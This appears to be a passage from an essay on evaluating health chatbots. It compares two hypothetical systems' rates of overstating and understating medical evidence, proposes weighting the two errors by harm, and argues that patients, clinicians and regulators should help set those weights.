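| Group (50 questions each) | System A: matched | System A: overstated | System A: understated | System B: matched | System B: overstated | System B: understated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 48 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 0 | 22 |
| Weak evidence | 28 | 22 | 0 | 46 | 2 | 2 |
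| Contested | 32 | 16 | 2 | 42 | 1 | 7 |
| Recently changed | 42 | 7 | 1 | 34 | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 150 | 45 | 5 | 150 | 5 | 45 |

Both systems match the evidence on 75% of questions, so they would get the same accuracy score. But System A makes treatments with weak evidence sound proven, and System B's answers make settled science sound uncertain. Telling System A to hedge more could lead it to make System B's mistake instead.

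Which is better depends on how much harm each error does:

cost = (h × O) + (u × U)

- *O* and *U* are the numbers of overstated and understated answers.
- *h* and *u* are the harm from one error of each kind.

If overstatement is twice as harmful (h = 2, u = 1), System A has a weighted harm score of 95 and System B has 55. If understatement is twice as harmful, the scores are reversed. Using the same weights for every question is crude, because overstating the benefit of magnesium may waste a little money, whereas understating the benefit of a vaccine could put a child in hospital.

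How often a system matches the evidence also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 80% of real users' questions are settled and the rest are split equally among the other three groups. System A would then match the evidence about 90% of the time and System B 61%. Developers should therefore report results for each group and estimate how often users ask each kind of question.

### What each measure misses

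| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the text | Whether the wording fits the evidence | Whether users read and understand it |
| Repeated questions | Whether the answer is stable | An error that appears every time |
| Simulated users | Some problems in long conversations | How much real people vary |
| Beliefs | Whether users understood the evidence | Whether they act on it |
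| Choices in a scenario | What users think they would do | Fear, cost and access to care |
| Memory | What remains after several weeks | People who drop out, who may differ from the rest |
| Trust | Whether users may come back | Whether the system deserves it |
| Actual behaviour | What users did | Whether they understood why |

Behaviour can be a misleading measure when the evidence is weak. Two well-informed people can make different choices about magnesium, so the number who buy it doesn't show how well the chatbot explained the trials. For such questions, what people believe is a better main measure than what they do. Behaviour matters more when the question is settled and one action is clearly best, such as calling an ambulance.

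### Who should decide which errors are acceptable

No experiment can determine how many understated answers are worth accepting to prevent one overstated answer. Bean and colleagues urge developers, policymakers and regulators to consider testing with users, but they do not address who should decide this.

Developers shouldn't set the weights alone, because they have interests of their own. Confident answers may please customers, while sending everyone to a doctor may protect the company but fill surgeries with people who don't need to be there. Patients bear most of the harm from both errors, so they should help to set the weights, along with clinicians and specialists in assessing evidence. A regulator or public health body could bring these groups together and publish the weights for each type of question before anyone sees the test results.

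Giving a public body the final word is also risky, as the CDC's changes to its autism page showed. Developers should therefore publish separate counts of overstated and understated answers, along with the questions and the answer key. A hospital or patients' group that disagrees with the official weights could then apply its own and might choose a different chatbot.
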